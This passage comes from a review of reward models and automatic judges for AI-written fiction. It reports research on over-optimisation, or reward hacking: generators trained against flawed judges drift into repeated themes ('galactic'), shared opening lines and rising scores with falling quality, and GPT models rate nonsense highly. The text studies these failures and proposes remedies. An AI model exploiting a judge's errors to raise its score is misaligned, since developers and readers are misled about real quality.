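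Marco and colleagues propose that differences in taste are one reason studies of AI fiction reach conflicting results. Reddit voters like twists and jokes, while LAMP's editors cut clichés and ornate phrases. A metric can learn either preference without learning the other. Language models proposed many of StoryRMB's rankings, which adds another standard. Taste alone doesn't easily explain why the LitBench model did well on Style Mimic, where the assumed winner is a well-known literary author.

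The available results can't separate these explanations, because the benchmarks differ in raters, length and authorship all at once. A direct test would have Reddit readers and professional writers judge the same set of AI and human stories, at two lengths.

### What a convincing validation would contain

A convincing study would start with the decision the metric is meant to support. To validate a metric for choosing drafts, researchers could take 200 new prompts and have two or three current models write several complete stories for each. They could keep human stories in a separate set, so that the metric can't score well just by telling human prose from machine prose.

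At least five readers would judge each comparison without knowing who wrote the stories, and they could call a tie. Two groups, such as regular readers of the genre and professional editors, would judge the same stories. Some readers would repeat some judgements weeks later, to show how much of the disagreement is noise. The researchers would report results for each group and publish every individual judgement.

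The metric's developers would fix the model, its prompt and any threshold for ties before seeing the labels. They would then report accuracy within each prompt and system, with intervals computed by resampling whole prompts. The same table would show how accurately one reader matches the others, along with results for three simple baselines: always choosing the longer story, an AI-text detector and a plain prompted judge.

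Finally, the developers would test the unchanged metric on at least one collection whose labels come from a different source. For example, they would test a metric trained on votes against editors' choices, and one trained on edits against readers' choices between whole stories. If a metric did well only on labels like those in its training data, the developers could recommend it for predicting the preferences of the group that supplied those labels, but not as a general measure of story quality.

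## What happens when stories are optimised for a metric

Validation measures how well a metric judges existing stories. Many developers also want to use the metric to improve the generator, the program that writes the stories. They have the generator write several drafts, use the metric to choose among them, and train the generator to write more stories like the chosen ones. They repeat this loop hundreds of times. The stories change with every round, so the metric soon has to judge stories unlike any in its validation set.

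### How training amplifies a metric's errors

Using a metric to pick the best of several drafts, without training the model on it, is fairly safe. Suppose the metric's scores correlate at 0.3 with quality. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in score, but only about 0.5 (0.3 × 1.8) above average in quality. Most of its lead in score comes from errors in its favour, but it is still likely to be better than a random draft. StoryReward and the Writing Quality Reward Model both did well in tests of this kind.

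Training is riskier because the generator also learns from the metric's errors. If a metric slightly overrates stories set in space, they will be slightly more common among the chosen drafts than among the rejected ones. The generator then writes more space stories, the metric overrates those as well, and their share grows. The score alone can't show how much of an improvement is real. Over-optimisation, which researchers also call reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

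Developers mostly use one of two training methods. In group training (the common version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation), the generator writes a group of G stories for one prompt. Each story's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

Training makes stories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

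In online preference training, the generator writes two stories and a judge picks one. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y^+)$ is the probability the generator now gives the chosen story, $\pi_0(y^+)$ is the probability the original generator gave it, and $y^-$ is the rejected story. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the generator can drift from the original. To bring the loss down to 0.05, the difference in square brackets has to reach 30 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 150 when $\beta = 0.02$.

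### Almost every story contains "galactic"

LitBench's own reward model provides a clear example of over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used the reward model to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen generator. At each of 200 steps, the generator wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or about 100,000 stories in all. The researchers also tested snapshots of the generator on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate benchmark judged by a language model.

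| | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score during training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark score at the end | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The second column shows a remedy that subtracts points for such habits.

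The reward model had become a poor metric, giving higher scores to the stories that the outside benchmark rated lower. The two generators' scores differ by 1.26, which in a Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a 78% chance that readers would prefer the higher-scoring story. The benchmark's judge is also a language model, so its scores don't prove that readers would have noticed a decline in each story, but readers would not want the same theme for every prompt.

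### Smaller judges train generators

The most detailed study of this loop for stories is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov published in October 2026. They wanted to know whether the judge that does best on fixed pairs of stories also trains the best generator. All their models belong to the Qwen3 family. The experiment had four stages:

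1. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters (32B) on 21,000 LitBench pairs. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the Reddit votes 79% of the time. This became the reference judge.
2. The reference judge relabelled about 21,800 pairs of human stories. The researchers trained smaller judges, from 0.6B to 14B, to predict its choices. At each size, one judge answered "A" or "B" directly and another wrote out its reasoning first.
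3. The small judges trained generators of 0.6B to 8B. A judge compared each pair of new stories in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out.
4. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the generator's stories. The reference judge compared these samples, and the results gave each snapshot an Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

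Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the generators trained by direct judges usually did better than those trained by reasoning judges. The table shows the size of that lead, comparing each generator at its best.

| Generator | Judge | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | -35 | -134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | -32 to 104 |
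| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | -67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge won in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead over all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the comparisons between stories. Each row compares two single training runs, and repeating them could change the result. If neither kind of judge were better, one of them would still win at least seven of eight independent settings about 7% of the time. The eight settings here aren't fully independent, since half of them use the same pair of 4B judges.

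Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the generator. The 4B generator reached 1488 with a direct 4B judge and 1719 with a direct 14B judge. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one (1507 versus 1451).

### Why the more accurate judge can be the worse trainer

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but the result of training on its scores also depends on which mistakes it makes. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random, so they partly cancel out over thousands of stories. The other makes most of its mistakes by favouring stories that open with a storm. A generator trained on the second judge's scores will soon open every story with a storm. Few human stories open that way, so testing the judge's accuracy on them won't reveal the problem.

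Raychev and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge may learn arguments that work for human stories but become unreliable for a generator's stories, though they did not measure this. They found that generators trained by reasoning judges declined by an average of 130 Elo points after their peak, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

In one run, a 4B reasoning judge trained a 4B generator. Between steps 320 and 460, the generator's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 according to that judge but fell from 803 to 501 according to the reference judge. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared. A fall of about 300 points means that the reference judge would choose the earlier version's stories over the later version's about 85% of the time. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the rating fluctuated, and it was 577 ten steps before the end.

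A partly trained judge could also be more useful than a fully trained one. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training. It agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the generator trained with the 250-step version was rated higher. This shows that picking the most accurate judge can be a mistake, though a single comparison doesn't establish that developers should stop training a judge early.

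### The shared opening line

The highest-rated stories could still lack variety. Raychev and colleagues examined stories from a 4B generator at its peak, after training by a direct 4B judge, and found that 94% had the same opening line even though they were written for different prompts.

The judge couldn't have properly penalised this loss of variety, because it compared only two stories at a time. It would rate a good opening line as highly the hundredth time as the first. The same is true of any metric that scores one story or compares one pair, and of a human reader who sees only one story. Yet loss of variety is a serious fault in a generator, since someone who uses it twice will notice.

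The reference judge had the same blind spot, and it supplied all the ratings in the main experiment. It was also a direct judge, so it may have favoured the generators trained with the small direct judges.

To check, the researchers had a larger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compare the peak outputs on 80 prompts. It chose the stories from the direct judges' generators 42 times, with a margin of error from 42% to 63%, so the check was inconclusive about which kind of judge trains better. It does cast doubt on the size of the advantage, because the Elo leads of 135 and 269 in the two settings tested would imply about 60 wins out of 80. Part of the shortfall is expected, since the researchers used the reference judge to pick each generator's best snapshot.

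The study is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicts how useful it is in training. It is weak evidence that training with direct judges produces stories readers would like more, because no people rated the generated stories.

### RLCS and UniCreative

People judged the results of RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling), an Alibaba system that *Rewarding Creativity* introduced in January 2026. Its generator, a 72B Qwen model with extra training on fiction, continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part. Its examples were excerpts of up to 2,000 characters from published novels, so the study tested passages, not complete stories.

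The RLCS judge writes an analysis of two continuations and then picks one. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper's main text describes more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters in addition to the training labels from language models, but the appendix attributes the preference data to language models.

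To train the generator, the researchers pick one continuation from each group at random. Every other continuation in the group gets a reward of 1 if the judge prefers it to the chosen one and -1 if not. They also weight the results, so that a win counts half as much if the generator was confident in what it wrote and one and a half times as much if it was unsure. This puts less emphasis on patterns the generator has already learned.

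Human annotators then compared continuations for 300 new prompts:

| RLCS compared with | RLCS better | Tie | RLCS worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its generator before this training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A generator trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row matters most here because it compares the same generator before and after optimisation. A judge with 68.3% accuracy can evidently still improve a generator. A better story gets an average reward of about 0.37 against a worse one, and over many comparisons that is enough to improve the generator's stories, as long as it doesn't learn to exploit the judge's errors. These win rates don't measure variety, because annotators compared stories for one prompt at a time.

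The evidence for *UniCreative* (2026) is weaker. Wei, Zhu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to write both long texts and short ones, such as slogans and greetings. Their judge first writes criteria suited to the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting, and then compares two texts. The generator writes six texts per request, and each gains 2 points for beating another text from the group or loses 2 points for failing to.

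A long text without a written plan loses 5 points, as does a short text with one. Texts of unsuitable length also lose points. Wei and colleagues call the larger models' ability to tell which requests need a plan "emergent", but the training rewarded that choice, and the 5-point penalty for getting it wrong was larger than the 4-point difference between winning and losing.

The 8B generator's score on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing tasks, rose from 77.1 to 82.4. In literature and art, one of six subject areas, it rose from 73.7 to 80.8. A language model gave these scores using criteria written for each task, much as UniCreative's own judge does. The generator may therefore have learned both how to write better and what this kind of judge rewards.

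It is also unclear whose opinions the UniCreative judge reproduces. The abstract claims close agreement with experts, but the appendix describes agreement with commercial language models. The judge's 80.7% on LitBench may instead measure agreement with Reddit votes, because the same table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73.1%, which matches that model's published agreement with those votes.

Two automatic judges can give very different results for how much a generator has improved, even when nobody has trained it on either. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, trained a small Llama model to stop flattering users. LitBench's reward model then chose the new version's stories over the original's 88.2% of the time, but the score on the EQ-Bench writing test rose only from 40.2 to 42.0. A Qwen model had a lower win rate on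 LitBench (70.5%) but a larger gain on the writing test, from 31.1 to 34.2.

### Does written reasoning help a judge?

Studies seem to disagree on whether a judge should write out its reasons, but much of the disagreement disappears when the results are grouped by how the judge learned to reason. LitBench's generative model became less accurate when it wrote out its reasons, and reasoning models had no general advantage on WritingPreferenceBench. In the October 2026 study, however, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs.

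| Judge | Training | Source of the test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | None | Reference judge | 60.0% |
| Same | Its own reasoning, where it led to the right answer | Reference judge | 60.7% |
| Same | Copying a 32B model's reasoning | Reference judge | 64.7% |
| Same | Reinforcement learning | Reference judge | 83.2% |
| 32B model in *Rewarding Creativity* | Copying Gemini's reasoning | Screenwriters | 63.1% |
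| Same | Copying, then reinforcement learning | Screenwriters | 68.3% |

Training a judge to copy another model's reasons helps little. One likely cause is that a rationale may run to hundreds of words while the verdict is a single letter, so most of the training teaches the judge how to phrase an argument. Reinforcement learning has the judge try several lines of reasoning and rewards those that reach the right verdict. It raised accuracy in both studies, though by very different amounts.

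The labels explain some of that difference. The 83.2% measures agreement with the reference judge, which disagrees with 21% of the votes. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the 4B judge would agree with the votes only about 69% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because models tend to make errors on the same pairs. Still, 83.2% can't be compared directly with the 78% that LitBench's best models achieved on the votes themselves. A language model's choices are also likely to be more regular than human readers' choices, and therefore easier to predict.

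Screenwriters' choices are harder to predict. The Alibaba researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the pairs their screenwriters had labelled, showing it each pair in both orders. It matched the human label both times on only about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs. Choosing at random would match both times on a quarter of them.

These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and the direct judges by supervised learning, so the advantage on fixed pairs could come from the reasoning or from the training method. In the Alibaba study, a Bradley-Terry model without written reasoning reached only 54.1%, but LitBench's Bradley-Terry model did as well as any generative one, so a lack of reasoning can't fully explain the low score. A fair test would train both kinds of judge by the same method on the same human labels.

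For now, a developer who wants to predict labels on existing stories has good reason to try a reasoning judge trained by reinforcement learning. A direct judge is a sensible first choice for training a generator. It uses less compute because it writes one letter per comparison instead of an argument, and there is no good evidence that training with the reasoning judge produces better stories.

### Nonsense with high marks

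Over-optimisation can happen only if some bad text scores highly and the generator can find it. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, showed that such text is easy to write by hand. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes his tests of OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of ten. One of the most extreme versions ends "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum. Photons whispering prayers". The models rated it highly, and they consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on.

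He had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. The phrases could also have entered later training data by accident. Either way, published phrases are of little use for testing later models, so anyone repeating the experiment needs new ones. No other group appears to have published a replication.

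Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, told the news agency AFP that he wasn't sure people are so very different. His doubt is reasonable for the milder versions, since readers also sometimes mistake obscurity for depth. Testing this would require human readers to rate the same sentences. Shevlin still thought the effect could leave processes with little human oversight open to exploitation, and gave the example of journals that use language models to review submissions.

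Like a dishonest author, a generator in training can benefit from a metric's flaws, but it needs no intention to deceive. If noun-heavy nonsense gets a 9 and a plain story gets a 6, training will favour the nonsense. Heilig warns that such biases could pass from one model to the next as companies use models to judge other models' writing. His tests show that nonsense can get high marks, but not that those marks have shaped any particular model's prose.

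### Stopping early, penalties and new readers

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, stopping at the best point would have avoided a 4.1-point drop on the outside benchmark. That point is hard to detect because the training metric's score is still rising, and no fixed number of steps is safe for every generator. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B generator in the October 2026 study peaked at about step 130 and the 4B generator at about step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best when training ended at step 460.

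Stopping training early doesn't guarantee variety. The stories with the shared opening line came from the generator's highest-rated snapshot, so a developer who had stopped there would still have got them.

Another option is to raise $\beta$, which holds the generator closer to its original version and limits both the damage and the improvement. When Raychev and colleagues tried five values with a direct judge, the loosest setting (0.002) reached the highest reference rating, 1122, and the tightest (0.1) reached about 378. These runs covered 260 steps, and a loose setting might do worse in a longer run.

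Baldo and colleagues got better results by changing the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent stories along with their scores, and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a habit that it finds in stories for at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new story for all the current penalties. The reward becomes

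$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

In a Bradley-Terry model, a half-point lead gives a story a 62% chance of being preferred, so one half-point penalty cancels that lead and several cancel a larger one. The researchers drop a penalty once no sampled story triggers it.

With penalties, the final benchmark score was 5.7 points higher than with the reward model alone. The best score was 3.2 points higher, so penalties did more than stopping early could have. Penalties help because the model writing them processes many stories at once and can detect a repeated theme. However, a habit goes unpenalised until the model detects it. In a parallel experiment on counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered it. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method had found did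 not prevent new over-optimisation.

A developer could also reward variety directly, for example by adding points for a story's distance from the others in its group. Raychev and colleagues cite earlier work by Chung and colleagues on how training for a high win rate can make writing more uniform. None of the four training studies described here added a reward for variety, so they don't show how well it works. The choice of distance measure would matter, because two stories with the same first line can still have very different embeddings. As with novelty scores, a story could also earn a higher reward by ignoring the prompt. Comparing only stories for the same prompt would miss repetition across prompts, such as a generator that writes a varied set of space adventures for every prompt.

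New human judgements are the most trustworthy check, but of the four studies only *Rewarding Creativity* used people to judge the generator's stories. Cost is probably the reason the others didn't. Comparing five snapshots with the original generator on 400 prompts each would take 4,000 readings, or about 200 hours at three minutes a story. A developer can save money by using a second judge from a different model family to detect a decline, and calling in readers when the two judges disagree. Some of those readers should get ten stories for ten different prompts, because a reader can't notice a shared opening line from one story alone.
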